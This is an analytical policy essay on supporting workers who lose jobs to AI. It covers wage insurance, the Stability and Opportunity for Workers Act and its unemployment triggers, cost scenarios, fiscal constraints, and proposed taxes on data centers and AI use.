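AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) argues that workers displaced by AI need different help because people whose whole industry is automating cannot wait for conditions to improve or find similar work elsewhere. It proposes a separate insurance fund that would include freelancers, pay more to those who need longer retraining, and charge more to companies that use a lot of AI. The economist Ioana Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that would give workers displaced by AI longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. She would pair it with an income guarantee in case jobs become permanently scarce.

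Gimbel says "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders" and wants a safety net that works whatever the shock turns out to be. Searchlight's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* also supports expanding programs for all unemployed workers, and criticizes OpenAI for proposing aid tied to displacement in particular industries. Stevenson's argument for supporting incomes directly was about the pandemic, but it applies equally well whatever caused the job loss. Equitable Growth notes that it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker displaced by AI much more than a low-wage worker laid off for another reason.

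The second side seems to have the better argument. A laid-off claims handler has the same rent to pay whether the cause was software or a merger. Some people displaced by AI will have a harder time finding work because demand for their skills has fallen everywhere, but officials can see that from how long people are out of work and how much less they earn afterwards, without anyone having to prove what caused the layoff.

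Wage insurance pays according to how much a worker's wages fall, so it doesn't need a test of what caused the layoff. It pays a lot to someone whose skills have lost their value and nothing to someone who loses a job in a merger and finds another at the same pay. The government needs to know only that the worker was laid off and what the old and new jobs paid, and states already collect wage data from employers. Dropping the cause test is an old idea. In 1973 President Nixon proposed phasing out TAA in favor of better unemployment benefits for everyone, but Congress expanded TAA the following year.

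### Litan's transition insurance

Robert Litan helped write proposals for wage insurance in 1986 and 2001 and published another in 2015. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, which Litan published with the Brookings Institution in late 2026, gives new details and costs for a way to protect workers from disruption by AI.

Whether wage insurance is affordable depends on how many people lose their jobs and how far their pay falls. Suppose, hypothetically, that it covers everyone who is laid off, and that 2 million people a year take new jobs paying $10,000 less. If the program replaces half the lost pay for two years, each person gets $5,000 a year. With 4 million people enrolled at any time, the program costs $20 billion a year, or about $125 for each of roughly 160 million workers.

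If AI doubled both the number of people and the average pay cut, the cost would quadruple to $80 billion, or $500 per worker. Keeping the old $10,000 cap would hold it to $40 billion at most, but would leave the people with the biggest losses mostly uninsured. Extra taxes from people returning to work sooner would offset some of the cost. How much depends on whether TAA's results hold in a program at least a hundred times as large, and they probably wouldn't hold fully when vacancies are scarce.

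Participation in such a plan also has to be mandatory. Hyman and colleagues note that there is no real private market for wage insurance, probably because the people who expect to lose their jobs would be the first to buy it. AI makes this problem worse, since software developers and customer service staff already suspect they are at risk. A voluntary plan would attract them and few others, so premiums would have to be high. A payroll contribution from everyone avoids this, but nurses and plumbers would then help insure the salaries of people who earn more than they do.

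Wage insurance would be easier to end than any of the pandemic programs. Each worker's payments stop after two years, so Congress would not have to choose a date to end everyone's support at once. The payments also shrink if the worker's pay recovers. But they start only when someone finds a job, so they don't help people who can't find one. They also don't help new graduates, who have no previous wage to insure.

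## The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act and automatic triggers

People not covered by wage insurance would depend on unemployment benefits. On October 23, 2026, Senate Democrats proposed rebuilding those benefits through the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, from Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon. The bill is the clearest attempt so far to turn the pandemic's emergency benefits into standing law. An *automatic trigger* would start or stop extra weeks of benefits when a measured indicator crosses a set level, with no new vote in Congress.

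Most of the bill is older than the current worry about AI. Evermore notes that bipartisan commissions recommended similar reforms in 1980 and 1996. The Senate Finance Committee (2021) published an early discussion draft, and in July 2025 Wyden introduced a full bill, the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act adds a program of "transition wages" for people who retrain and a small scholarship pilot. Both bills cover short-time work, emergency benefits, an allowance for jobseekers and the triggers. The rules given below for those four parts come from the 2025 bill.

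### What every state would have to pay

The 2026 bill sets three minimum standards for regular benefits. States would have to offer at least 26 weeks, more than double the current maximum in Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina. They would have to replace 75 percent of a worker's earnings in their best recent quarter, up to a weekly maximum. That maximum could not be lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. In symbols, the weekly benefit is

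$$B = \min\left(C,\ \frac{0.75\,Q}{13}\right), \qquad C \ge \tfrac{2}{3}\,W$$

where $Q$ is earnings in the best quarter (13 weeks), $C$ is the state's maximum and $W$ is its average weekly wage.

The software developer on $120,000 earns $30,000 a quarter, so the formula gives $1,731 a week. If the state's average wage is $1,500 a week, the lowest maximum it could set is $1,000, which would replace 43 percent of the developer's previous pay. Over 26 weeks the developer would get $26,000, compared with $3,600 in the low-benefit state from the earlier example. With that maximum, anyone earning up to $1,333 a week, or about $69,000 a year, would still get the full 75 percent.

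The table compares this with the hypothetical state that pays half of previous wages, up to $500 a week, with and without the pandemic supplement.

| Previous weekly pay | Regular UI | With the $600 supplement | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 50% | 170% | 75% |
| $1,000 | 50% | 110% | 75% |
| $2,308 | 22% | 48% | 43% |

The developer would get almost as much under the bill as with the $600 supplement, and nobody on steady pay would get more from benefits than from work. But workers with uneven pay could: someone who earned $1,000 a week in one busy quarter and $500 a week for the rest of the year would get $750 a week, more than their average pay of $625. Basing the formula on the best two quarters would reduce the problem.

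The bill would also let people whose hours AI has reduced claim a partial benefit while they earn less than their weekly benefit amount. The state would have to disregard earnings up to a third of that amount. If the developer found part-time work at $600 a week, the state would disregard $333 and subtract the other $267 from the $1,000 benefit. The developer would then have a total of $1,333 a week.

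States would have until January 1, 2028, to change their laws. Congress would enforce the standards through the federal unemployment tax. Employers pay 6 percent on the first $7,000 of each worker's pay, minus a 5.4-point credit if their state meets federal requirements. If a state ignored the new standards, its employers' bill could rise from $42 to $420 per worker a year. The lead time would give agencies a chance to fix the software limits that led Congress to use a flat supplement in 2020, but a shock in 2027 would hit the old system in any state that had not acted early.

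### The pandemic programs and their successors

| Pandemic program | Closest successor | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weeks for people whose benefits had run out | Extended benefits | The unemployment rate starts and stops them |
| $600 and $300 supplements | 75 percent formula, plus emergency enhanced benefits | A share of old pay replaces the flat sum |
| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) | Jobseeker allowance | Modest flat payment, with no need to prove why the work ended |
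| Work sharing in about half the states | Short-time compensation everywhere | Every state must run a program |
| None | Transition wages | Extra support during retraining |

The emergency enhanced benefits would probably do nothing in an AI labor shock, although they look like the closest successor to the $600 supplement. According to the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025), they raise the replacement rate to 100 percent during public health emergencies and other major disasters or emergencies. Mass layoffs by profitable insurers are unlikely to count as such an emergency.

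The jobseeker allowance would fill the coverage gap that matters most in an AI labor shock. It would pay $250 a week, usually for up to 26 weeks, to people who are looking for work and qualify for little or nothing in regular unemployment benefits. A new graduate, who gets nothing today, could draw $6,500. Applicants would have to be at least 19 or have finished high school, and their income would have to be below the cap on earnings subject to Social Security tax. When unemployment is above 7.5 percent, people with a documented history of self-employment would get a supplement that raises their benefits to about 75 percent of the earnings on their last tax return.

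This design is more cautious than PUA because a false claim is worth less at $250 a week, and the larger payments require tax records. But a freelance translator who has lost most of their clients would get only the flat payment unless unemployment was very high. The 2025 bill would also move some gig workers into regular UI by applying the "ABC test", which treats workers as employees unless the company can show that they are independent.

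The 2025 rules on short-time compensation would cover people who have lost up to 80 percent of their hours and let employers file claims for their staff. Suppose an insurer cuts its claims team from five days a week to three. A handler who earned $1,000 a week would get $600 in wages and $300 in benefits (two-fifths of the full $750), or $900 in total. Evermore thinks wider use of work sharing during the pandemic could have changed the debate about why people weren't returning to work. In an AI shock, it would mostly delay layoffs, as part-time furlough would.

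Transition wages are the part of the Act written for job losses from AI. Blake reports that workers displaced by technological change could receive up to 26 additional weeks of support while they retrain, and cites a Roll Call article that describes income support of up to two years. The two-year figure may combine 26 weeks of regular benefits, 52 weeks of extended benefits and 26 weeks of transition wages. If so, someone who lost a job while unemployment was low would get only one year, without the extended benefits. That might be long enough for a bookkeeping certificate but not a nursing degree, and the gains from Trade Adjustment Assistance faded in states where training was short.

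The program would also bring back the problem of proving what caused a layoff. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes transition wages as help for workers "displaced by AI disruption." A claims handler whose employer blamed the layoff on a merger might not qualify. Unlike the AI program, most of Wyden's bill helps people who lose a job for any reason.

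### How the triggers would work

Congress extended the pandemic benefits at the last minute more than once. In December 2020 President Trump signed an extension hours before payments to millions of people were due to lapse. The late extension still interrupted benefits because states had to reprogram their systems, according to Evermore. Another extension in March 2021 caused confusion over whether people should first use up their weeks of pandemic benefits or those from the permanent program. A single standing program would avoid both the interruptions and the confusion.

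The permanent program already has triggers, but one of them works badly when unemployment stays high. It uses the insured unemployment rate, which counts only people receiving benefits, and requires that rate to be at least 20 percent higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. If the rate jumped to 6 percent and stayed there, the extra weeks would eventually stop because 6 percent was no longer an increase. The 2025 bill removes that condition, leaving a simple 5 percent threshold, and adds others that use the total unemployment rate averaged over three months:

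| Condition | Extra weeks |
|---|---|
| National rate at least 0.5 points above its lowest three-month average of the past year | 13 |
| State or national rate of at least 5.5% | 13 |
| Both of the above | 26 |
| State or national rate of at least 6.5% | 26 |
| State or national rate of at least 7.5% | 39 |
| State or national rate of at least 8.5% | 52 |

CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes the new bill as doubling benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. Under the 2025 rules, the 52 weeks are added to the regular 26, for a total of 78, so the developer could draw $78,000. The 2025 text also seems to add 13 weeks to the higher tiers when unemployment has risen quickly, which would bring the extra weeks to 65, although the official summary gives a maximum of 52.

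After a trigger switched off, people could keep drawing the extra weeks of benefits already in their accounts for up to six months. This is a sensible precaution, given how sharply spending fell when the $600 supplement stopped.

### One sector loses 30 percent of its jobs

Suppose a sector with 4 percent of US employment loses 30 percent of its jobs to AI within a year. That is 1.2 percent of all jobs, or about 1.9 million. If unemployment starts at 4.0 percent, it would rise to at most about 5.2 percent unless the losses spread, for example to the businesses where those workers spend their money. The increase would be smaller if some of the workers found other jobs or stopped looking.

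This is far below 8.5 percent. Even if the sector lost every job, unemployment would reach only about 7.8 percent. Unemployment would rise from 4.0 to 8.5 percent only if the country lost almost 5 percent of its jobs and nobody who lost one found another.

The trigger for a half-point rise in unemployment would still fire, and every state would get 13 extra weeks of benefits. Economists call this test the Sahm rule, after Claudia Sahm, who proposed it as an early recession signal that could start automatic payments. It would probably fire within the first several months, but the national 5.5 percent trigger would not.

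Some states would get more help. A state that also started at 4.0 percent would reach 5.5 percent if the sector employed a little over 5 percent of its workers. The two triggers together would then give it 26 extra weeks. It would reach 8.5 percent only if the sector employed nearly 16 percent of its workers.

Whether the half-point test is met depends heavily on how quickly jobs disappear. If the same 1.9 million jobs disappeared evenly over two years, the increase within any twelve-month window would be about half a point, so the trigger might only just activate. Over three years, it wouldn't activate. Workers laid off in a slow decline need help less urgently because fewer people are competing for new jobs, but they have the same bills to pay.

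The rule for ending support is also a poor fit for a lasting shock. Suppose unemployment climbs from 4.0 to 5.2 percent and stays there. After about a year, the past year's low is also 5.2 percent, so the half-point test is no longer met. Support continues until the three-month average has fallen for two months in a row, is below 5.5 percent, and is less than 1.5 points above its level when the trigger fired. At 5.2 percent the last two conditions are already met, so a drift down to 5.0 percent would end support even though unemployment was still a full point higher than before the shock.

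That lets the support end cleanly, which few of the pandemic programs did. But the workers still searching after a year would tend to be those whose skills had lost the most value.

### Which indicators would do better?

A trigger can fail by missing a real shock or by firing when there isn't one. The Sahm rule gave a false alarm in the summer of 2024, when unemployment reached 4.3 percent and no recession followed. Providing thirteen extra weeks of benefits when they aren't needed does limited harm, since only people who have used up their regular benefits can draw them. Missing a real shock seems worse, and it is more likely when job losses are concentrated.

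An occupation trigger would track the affected workers directly, but the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate reaches few people in any one occupation. If it reached 1,000 workers in an occupation whose true unemployment rate was 4 percent, chance alone could easily put the measured rate anywhere from 2.8 to 5.2 percent. Among 50 such occupations, about ten would have a measured rate at least half a point too high in any given month. Averaging over several months would reduce these errors but slow the response. Payroll records like ADP's cover many more workers, but most states' own wage records do not include occupation. An occupation trigger would also miss new graduates, who have no previous occupation.

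Regional triggers have a longer history, since extended benefits already depend on state unemployment rates. But states are often too large for their rates to reflect local layoffs. If call centers in one county laid off 5,000 people in a state with 5 million workers, the state's rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. County rates would show the job losses, but they are noisier, and workers can live in a different county or state from their employer.

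Unemployment benefit claims are reported weekly, so a trigger based on them could respond quickly. In the sector example, 1.9 million layoffs over a year is about 37,000 a week, compared with roughly 211,000 new claims a week in 2026. The increase would be visible if every laid-off worker filed a claim. If only a quarter did, which is close to the share of potentially eligible people who applied in the 2022 data, claims would rise by about 9,000 a week, or 4 percent, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary fluctuation. Equitable Growth found that claims in 2026 were not rising along with known increases in the unemployment rate. Claims understate layoffs most in states that make claiming difficult, so a claims trigger would tend to withhold help where the system is already failing.

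Average unemployment duration comes closest to measuring how hard it is to find another job, which is what separates an AI shock from an ordinary one. But it falls at first when layoffs surge. If 100 people have been unemployed for an average of 20 weeks and 50 more lose their jobs today, the average drops to about 13 weeks. Longer benefits also lengthen job searches slightly, so benefits triggered by duration could help keep the trigger on.

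Time out of work would be more useful for deciding who gets help than for deciding when a whole program starts. Congress could offer transition wages to anyone who has been unemployed for 26 weeks and enrolls in training, whatever the national unemployment rate or the cause of the layoff. A developer displaced in a small, concentrated shock would qualify without having to prove that AI was responsible. However, some people would delay retraining or stay unemployed longer to reach the 26 weeks. The pandemic evidence suggests that this effect would be modest, though it comes from a period when few employers were hiring. Letting people enroll early if their old occupation was clearly shrinking would reduce the delay, though some occupations would be misjudged.

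### Support for a shock of unknown length

Anthropic's three tiers, which put the baseline at about 5 percent unemployment and recession-level disruption at about 10 percent, are much coarser than Wyden's steps. In the sector example, 1.9 million people lose their jobs, yet unemployment ends up almost exactly at Anthropic's baseline. Anthropic also advises watching labor force participation and wages, which would help, but officials would have to weigh those signals, and an automatic rule needs a number. The tiers make more sense as a guide to which policies Congress should prepare than as triggers.

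OpenAI has proposed extra help that starts when job displacement crosses set thresholds and then phases out automatically. Such a threshold would trigger help when a sector lost 30 percent of its jobs, even if the national unemployment rate barely changed. But officials would have to separate layoffs caused by AI from others, and Searchlight's objection to favoring particular industries would also apply.

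The phase-out could come too early if it followed the same measure as the start. Displacement stops once the sector has finished cutting jobs, which is about when waits for work are longest in Levy Yeyati's model. A better rule would start support when layoffs surge and end it when most of the people laid off have found work.

Marinescu's plan depends less on predicting how long the shock will last. A laid-off claims handler could first receive AI Adjustment Insurance, then move to the income guarantee if jobs became permanently scarce, so the government would not have to decide in the first month whether the shock would last.

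Policymakers would still have to decide when jobs had become scarce enough to justify the guarantee. One option is to keep a low guarantee in place at all times, which needs no trigger but pays many people whom AI has not affected. The other is to wait for evidence, perhaps several years of falling employment and wages, but this raises the same measurement problem over a longer period and with higher stakes. The insurance half also depends on identifying workers displaced by AI. Pairing the guarantee with Wyden's broader benefits would remove that requirement.

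### Objections and prospects

Opponents of standing benefits can argue that Congress acted quickly in 2020 and that lawmakers who can see a crisis will design better help than a formula written years earlier. The sector test gives them some support, since the 2025 triggers suit a national recession better than concentrated job losses. But a formula provides a minimum while lawmakers debate, as they did for five months over the supplement in 2020, and Congress can still add more. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* accepts that the pace and scale of AI job losses are uncertain but argues that this does not excuse failing to help workers now.

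A second complaint is that longer benefits discourage work. Wyden's triggers partly address this by lengthening benefits mainly when jobs are scarce. They address it less well at 5.2 percent unemployment, when a laid-off nurse in a state with plenty of vacancies would get the same 13 extra weeks as a claims handler. But most nurses would find work before using up 26 weeks, so the waste would probably be small.

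States normally charge higher unemployment taxes to firms that lay off more people, a practice called experience rating. Under the 2025 bill, the federal government would pay the full cost of extended benefits only if states did not charge that cost to the former employers. That is reasonable in a recession, when the firms cutting jobs are often in trouble. But in an AI shock, a profitable insurer could dismiss 300 claims handlers and pay no extra tax for their second year of benefits.

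Wyden released the bill as draft legislation, along with a separate proposal to tax data centers. Blake reported that the bill was unlikely to get through the Republican-controlled Finance Committee. The National Employment Law Project, where Evermore works, has endorsed it, as have the Economic Security Project and Employ America. CBS News reported that other recent bills on AI and jobs have focused on training. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, nearly 80 percent of Americans said protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important.

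If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If the new version kept the 2028 deadline, states would have less than a year to change their laws and software.

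## What support would cost and who could pay for it

The cost of supporting displaced workers depends mostly on how many people need help, how much they get each week and how long they need it:

$$\text{cost} = N \times b \times w$$

Here $N$ is the average number of people receiving support at any one time, $b$ is the weekly payment and $w$ is the number of weeks the program runs. If 5 million people, about 3 percent of American workers, get $600 a week for a year, the program costs $156 billion. Supporting the 1.9 million people who lose their jobs in the sector example would cost about $59 billion a year.

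| People supported | Weekly payment | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $600 | 1 year | $156 billion |
| 5 million | $1,280 | 1 year | $333 billion |
| 5 million | $600 | 3 years | $468 billion |
| 15 million | $600 | 3 years | $1.4 trillion |
| 15 million | $1,280 | 3 years | $3.0 trillion |

The $1,280 payment is 80 percent of a $1,600 weekly wage, the same share of pay that British furlough covered. These figures exclude administrative costs and fraud, and they don't subtract the money the government gets back through federal income tax on unemployment benefits.

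These cases differ from 2020 more in how long support lasts than in the weekly amount. The pandemic unemployment programs spent $850 billion on 53 million people, or about $16,000 each. That is about 16 weeks of benefits at the spring 2020 average of $978 a week, including the supplement. Three years at $600 a week is $93,600 per person, so supporting 15 million people that way would cost 65 percent more than the pandemic programs did, even with a lower weekly payment and fewer than a third as many recipients.

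Anthropic's framework would limit the cost of long support by moving everyone toward a common minimum payment as extensions lengthen. Anthropic argues that paying people in proportion to their old wages for years is hard to justify. If 5 million people got $1,280 a week for the first year and $600 for the next two, the total would be $645 billion, compared with $998 billion for three years at $1,280. Well-paid workers with large mortgages would lose the most from the change.

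### Less room to borrow than in 2020

Governments borrowed to pay for the pandemic programs, and the US government had more room to borrow then. Its debt to outside investors was about 79 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the economy produces in a year. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines the budget under several AI scenarios, starting from official projections of debt at 101 percent of GDP in 2026 and 175 percent three decades later.

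The annual deficit has grown too, from about 4.6 percent of GDP in fiscal 2019 to a projected 5.8 percent, or $1.9 trillion, in 2026. Interest has risen fastest. It cost about $375 billion in fiscal 2019, or $31 billion a month. By May 2026 the government was paying $88 billion a month, roughly what it spends on defense and education combined, according to Fortune (2026).

Britain is in a similar position. Its public debt rose from a little over 80 percent of GDP when the pandemic began to about 95 percent in 2025. In the year to March 2025 the government borrowed about 5 percent of GDP, roughly twice the share it borrowed five years earlier. Its interest bill more than doubled over the same period.

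Either country could still borrow for a short emergency. The $1.4 trillion case is a little over 4 percent of one year's US GDP, and at 4 percent interest it would add about $56 billion a year to an interest bill of around $1 trillion. Permanent support would be harder to finance. Paying 15 million people $600 a week costs $468 billion a year, which would increase the current deficit by about a quarter. Anthropic calls deficit-financed income support "textbook countercyclical policy" when unemployment jumps, but thinks a lasting fall in demand for labor needs a lasting source of revenue.

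State unemployment funds could not pay for much support. They held about $75 billion in total at the start of 2020, enough to pay 5 million people $600 a week for 25 weeks. The pandemic drained many of them, and in 2025 California still owed the federal government about $20 billion that it had borrowed to pay benefits.

Refilling the funds through the unemployment tax would be simple, because employers already pay it. But raising $156 billion would take $975 a year for each of about 160 million workers, and the federal unemployment tax is now $42 per worker. A higher tax would also make workers more expensive to employ just as AI was making them easier to replace. Dynan and colleagues list higher general taxes, or taxes only on high earners, as alternatives.

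### Would the payments raise prices?

Inflation rose sharply in 2021, and economists still disagree about how much of it government support caused. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated in 2022 that pandemic support had added about 3 percentage points to US inflation by the end of 2021. In a 2023 study, Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard attributed most of the early surge to energy and food prices and to shortages of particular goods, and found that the tight labor market mattered more later. The two findings are partly compatible, because people who received government money and couldn't eat out bought more goods, which worsened the shortages.

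In 2020 governments replaced the incomes of people whose workplaces had stopped producing. In an AI labor shock, an insurer that lays off staff because AI can do their work would produce as much as before, and the wages it no longer pays would become profit. Whether benefits for the laid-off workers push up prices would depend on what the owners do with that profit.

Suppose AI takes over the work of 5 million people who earned $1,600 a week, or $416 billion a year in total, and all of that pay becomes profit. If workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they earn and owners spend 40 cents of each extra dollar, total spending falls by $208 billion. Benefits of $600 a week would restore about $140 billion of spending. Spending would still be lower than before the shock, so the payments should not cause general inflation. Benefits of $1,280 a week would add about $300 billion, leaving spending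 $92 billion higher than before the shock, and prices would tend to rise unless output had risen as well.

The 40 cents is a guess, but Dynan and colleagues point to the same mechanism. High-income owners of capital save a lot, so a large shift of income toward them could leave demand short of what the economy can supply, even outside recessions. Demand could instead exceed supply if companies spent their new profits on data centers and power plants, which would compete for builders and electricity. Individual prices, such as rents, could rise in either case, because displaced workers spend much of their money on rent and AI does little to increase the supply of housing.

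### A tax system that depends on wages

Governments tax wages more heavily than income from capital, such as profits, dividends and capital gains. If AI shifts income from workers to owners, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood point out, the tax system will collect a smaller share of a growing economy just as more people need support. US payroll taxes alone should bring in $1.8 trillion in 2026, compared with $404 billion from corporate income tax, according to official estimates in Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

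If $s$ is labor's share of income, and $\tau_L$ and $\tau_K$ are the average tax rates on labor and capital, then revenue $R$ as a share of total income $Y$ is

$$\frac{R}{Y} = \tau_K + (\tau_L - \tau_K)\,s$$

Dynan and colleagues give an average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent for the richest fifth of households. They use a rate of 15 percent for the capital income AI would generate. To get that figure, they average a rate of about 10 percent on new investments that only just cover their costs with 28 percent on other returns, then allow for some evasion.

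At those rates, the 5 million people's $416 billion in wages would yield about $108 billion in tax, while the same money as profit would yield about $62 billion. The government would lose $45 billion a year in revenue on top of paying $156 billion in benefits. This overstates the loss if the displaced workers are low-paid because, as Dynan and colleagues note, low-wage workers' federal tax rate may be close to the rate on capital, or even below it. The revenue loss would therefore be greater if AI mainly replaces software developers than if it mainly replaces call center staff.

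Labor's share of US income has been shrinking since about 1970, long before generative AI existed. AI could speed up the decline.

Federal revenue would not necessarily fall if labor's share of income fell. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from a Washington think tank that opposes special taxes on AI, puts labor's share at about 57 percent and calculates that it would have to drop by 5 percentage points in a single year before federal revenue fell. The formula gives a similar answer. With the rates above, a drop from 57 to 52 percent cuts revenue from 21.2 to 20.7 percent of income, and growth of 2.6 percent would make up the difference. So ITIF is probably right that a collapse in revenue is unlikely. But a government supporting several million more people needs revenue to rise.

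### Would growth pay for it?

Optimists argue that an economy transformed by AI would be rich enough to support everyone it displaced. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab project that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, by 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The full $216 billion would pay 5 million people $600 a week for a year, with $60 billion left over, but it would not cover 80 percent of their wages. Iselin and Nunn expect less revenue if the gains go mainly to capital.

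The same Yale economists expect debt to reach 118 percent of GDP in 2035 without an AI boom. With one, they expect about 108 percent, or 112 percent if the government gives displaced workers more generous help, worth roughly the $42,000 average value of retirement benefits, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). Supporting workers would use up a large part of the gain from growth, but the government would still be better off than without the boom. Martha Gimbel, who runs the lab, told Fortune that AI was unlikely to be a source of free, unlimited money.

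Economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve reached a gloomier result. They estimate that AI could take $2.2 trillion off deficits by 2036, but that the disruption it causes could cancel more than half of that (reported in Bove, 2026, *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*). Economists now try to model some effects that are easy to overlook, such as people living longer and drawing pensions for more years if AI improves medicine.

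The source of the savings matters as much as their size. Dynan and colleagues first consider a case in which AI adds half a percentage point to annual productivity growth and everyone benefits proportionally. After thirty years, debt is 39 percentage points of GDP lower than it otherwise would be. Only 2 of those points come from extra revenue. Thirty come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy, as it does under current law and official forecasting rules. For instance, retirees' benefits rise with prices rather than wages.

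The saving would therefore last only if Congress let public services and benefits fall steadily behind private incomes for a generation, and the economists doubt that it would. Over the past six decades, Congress has kept most of this spending roughly stable as a share of GDP. If it continued to, much of the money meant to support displaced workers would already be spent.

Growth also arrives late. In the same scenario, GDP is only about 5 percent higher after ten years, while an AI labor shock does its damage within two. Even in the economists' harshest scenario, where 6 percent of workers lose their jobs permanently, the losses are spread over three decades. A much faster boom would bring in money sooner, but it would probably also displace people sooner.

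### Taxing data centers

In August 2026, Senator Wyden published a separate plan to tax data centers and use the money to help workers and communities. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) sets out the details, and draft legislation followed in October. The plan would end several tax breaks for new data centers, including the right to deduct the full cost of equipment in the year of purchase. It would also tax operators' gross receipts at a "low single-digit rate."

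Large technology companies run data centers for their own use, so they could claim that a data center had hardly any sales. Wyden's staff would therefore assign the largest operators a minimum level of receipts for each center, based on its costs plus a typical profit. They would also exempt small operators and most equipment installed before 2024, and they anticipate attempts to avoid the tax by putting servers in orbit.

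Neither the August plan nor the October announcement estimates how much the tax would raise. At a 3 percent rate, raising $156 billion would require $5.2 trillion in taxable receipts, more than seven times the roughly $700 billion that Wyden's staff expect the biggest companies to spend on data centers this year. Even the $59 billion for the sector example would require almost $2 trillion in receipts.

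A related bill from Senator Mark Warner would end the immediate deduction for most AI data centers but would not tax their receipts. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026) estimate in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that it would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, or $18.2 billion after allowing for slower growth. The larger sum would pay 5 million people $600 a week for at most ten weeks. Nearly all of the money would come in the first five years, and the bill would lose revenue from 2034 because companies would still get their deductions, only later.

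The three work at the Tax Foundation, which generally opposes taxes that discourage investment. Their strongest objection to Wyden's plan is that a tax on receipts ignores costs. If a company keeps 10 cents of each dollar in sales, a 4 percent tax on receipts takes 40 percent of its profit. If it keeps 2 cents, the tax is twice its profit. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, gives the example of a $1 billion data center with $220 million in revenue and a 15 percent margin. A 3 percent tax on revenue would cost it $6.6 million, or a fifth of its profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where existing taxes already take 80 percent of the profit, the new tax would take the rest.

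Those examples assume that operators cannot raise their prices. With demand for computing power as strong as Wyden's staff describe, many could probably do so, and AI companies and their customers would then pay much of the tax. The risk that construction moves abroad seems more serious. Wyden's staff have not yet decided how to treat foreign data centers that serve American customers.

Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Their electricity use would be easy to measure, but the tax would raise little. Even if data centers used all the electricity in the United States, about 4 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, it would bring in only $40 billion.

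### The AI Horizon Fund

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill in September 2026 to create an AI Horizon Fund, funded by taxes on digital advertising, AI use and AI companies' "excess profits." The fund would pay for job programs and help for small businesses, and would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of wages for 26 weeks, as Wyden's bill would. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), the fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, which it would repay over time. The bill had no co-sponsors, and Kelly's office did not immediately say how much the taxes might raise.

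One advantage of funding support with a tax on excess profits is that it should raise the most when AI companies are doing best, which may be when they are displacing the most people. But AI could put people out of work while competition kept AI companies' profits low. The gains would then go to the companies' customers, and the fund would run short when workers needed it.

The bill's tax on AI use sets a price on "computational processing" but defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of data, as Leahey (2026) points out. The size of an answer is a poor measure of the computation needed to produce it. A one-megabyte picture would count as about 100 units, while a one-page solution to an engineering problem, which might take a model hours to find, would count as one.

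### Taxes on AI use

A House bill from Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two other Democrats avoids Leahey's objection by taxing dollar amounts. According to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), major AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of the tokens they sell or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services, whichever is more. Tokens are the small units of data that AI models process. Casar told The New York Times that using both measures would stop companies from gaming either one, according to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*.

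The rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent and rise above that level, so revenue would grow without a new vote. In the sector example, unemployment reaches only about 5.2 percent, so the rate would barely rise. The money would go to creating jobs in fields such as construction and child care, not to benefits.

Published estimates of what a tax like this might raise are scarce. The investor Mark Cuban has suggested charging less than 50 cents per million tokens and guesses that this would raise about $10 billion a year at first, according to Shark Tank Blog's *Mark Cuban Wants to Tax Every AI Token*. That would support 5 million people for a little over three weeks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has floated a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models. To pay for a year of support, that revenue would have to total $5.2 trillion, the same base the data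 center tax would need.

Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that all of these taxes face the same conflict. A tax high enough to slow automation shrinks the activity being taxed, while one low enough to raise steady revenue does little to slow automation. They add that businesses would pass a token tax on through the prices of ordinary goods, since so many use AI in production.

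Korinek and Lockwood offer a partial answer to who could pay. *Future tax policy* (Korinek 2026) argues for taxing AI services that people consume, but not AI that businesses use as productive capital. A person's chatbot subscription would be taxed, but the software that replaced the claims handlers would not. This is a sensible way to raise money without making production less efficient, but it would not make employers who automate pay directly. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, which had no say in the article.

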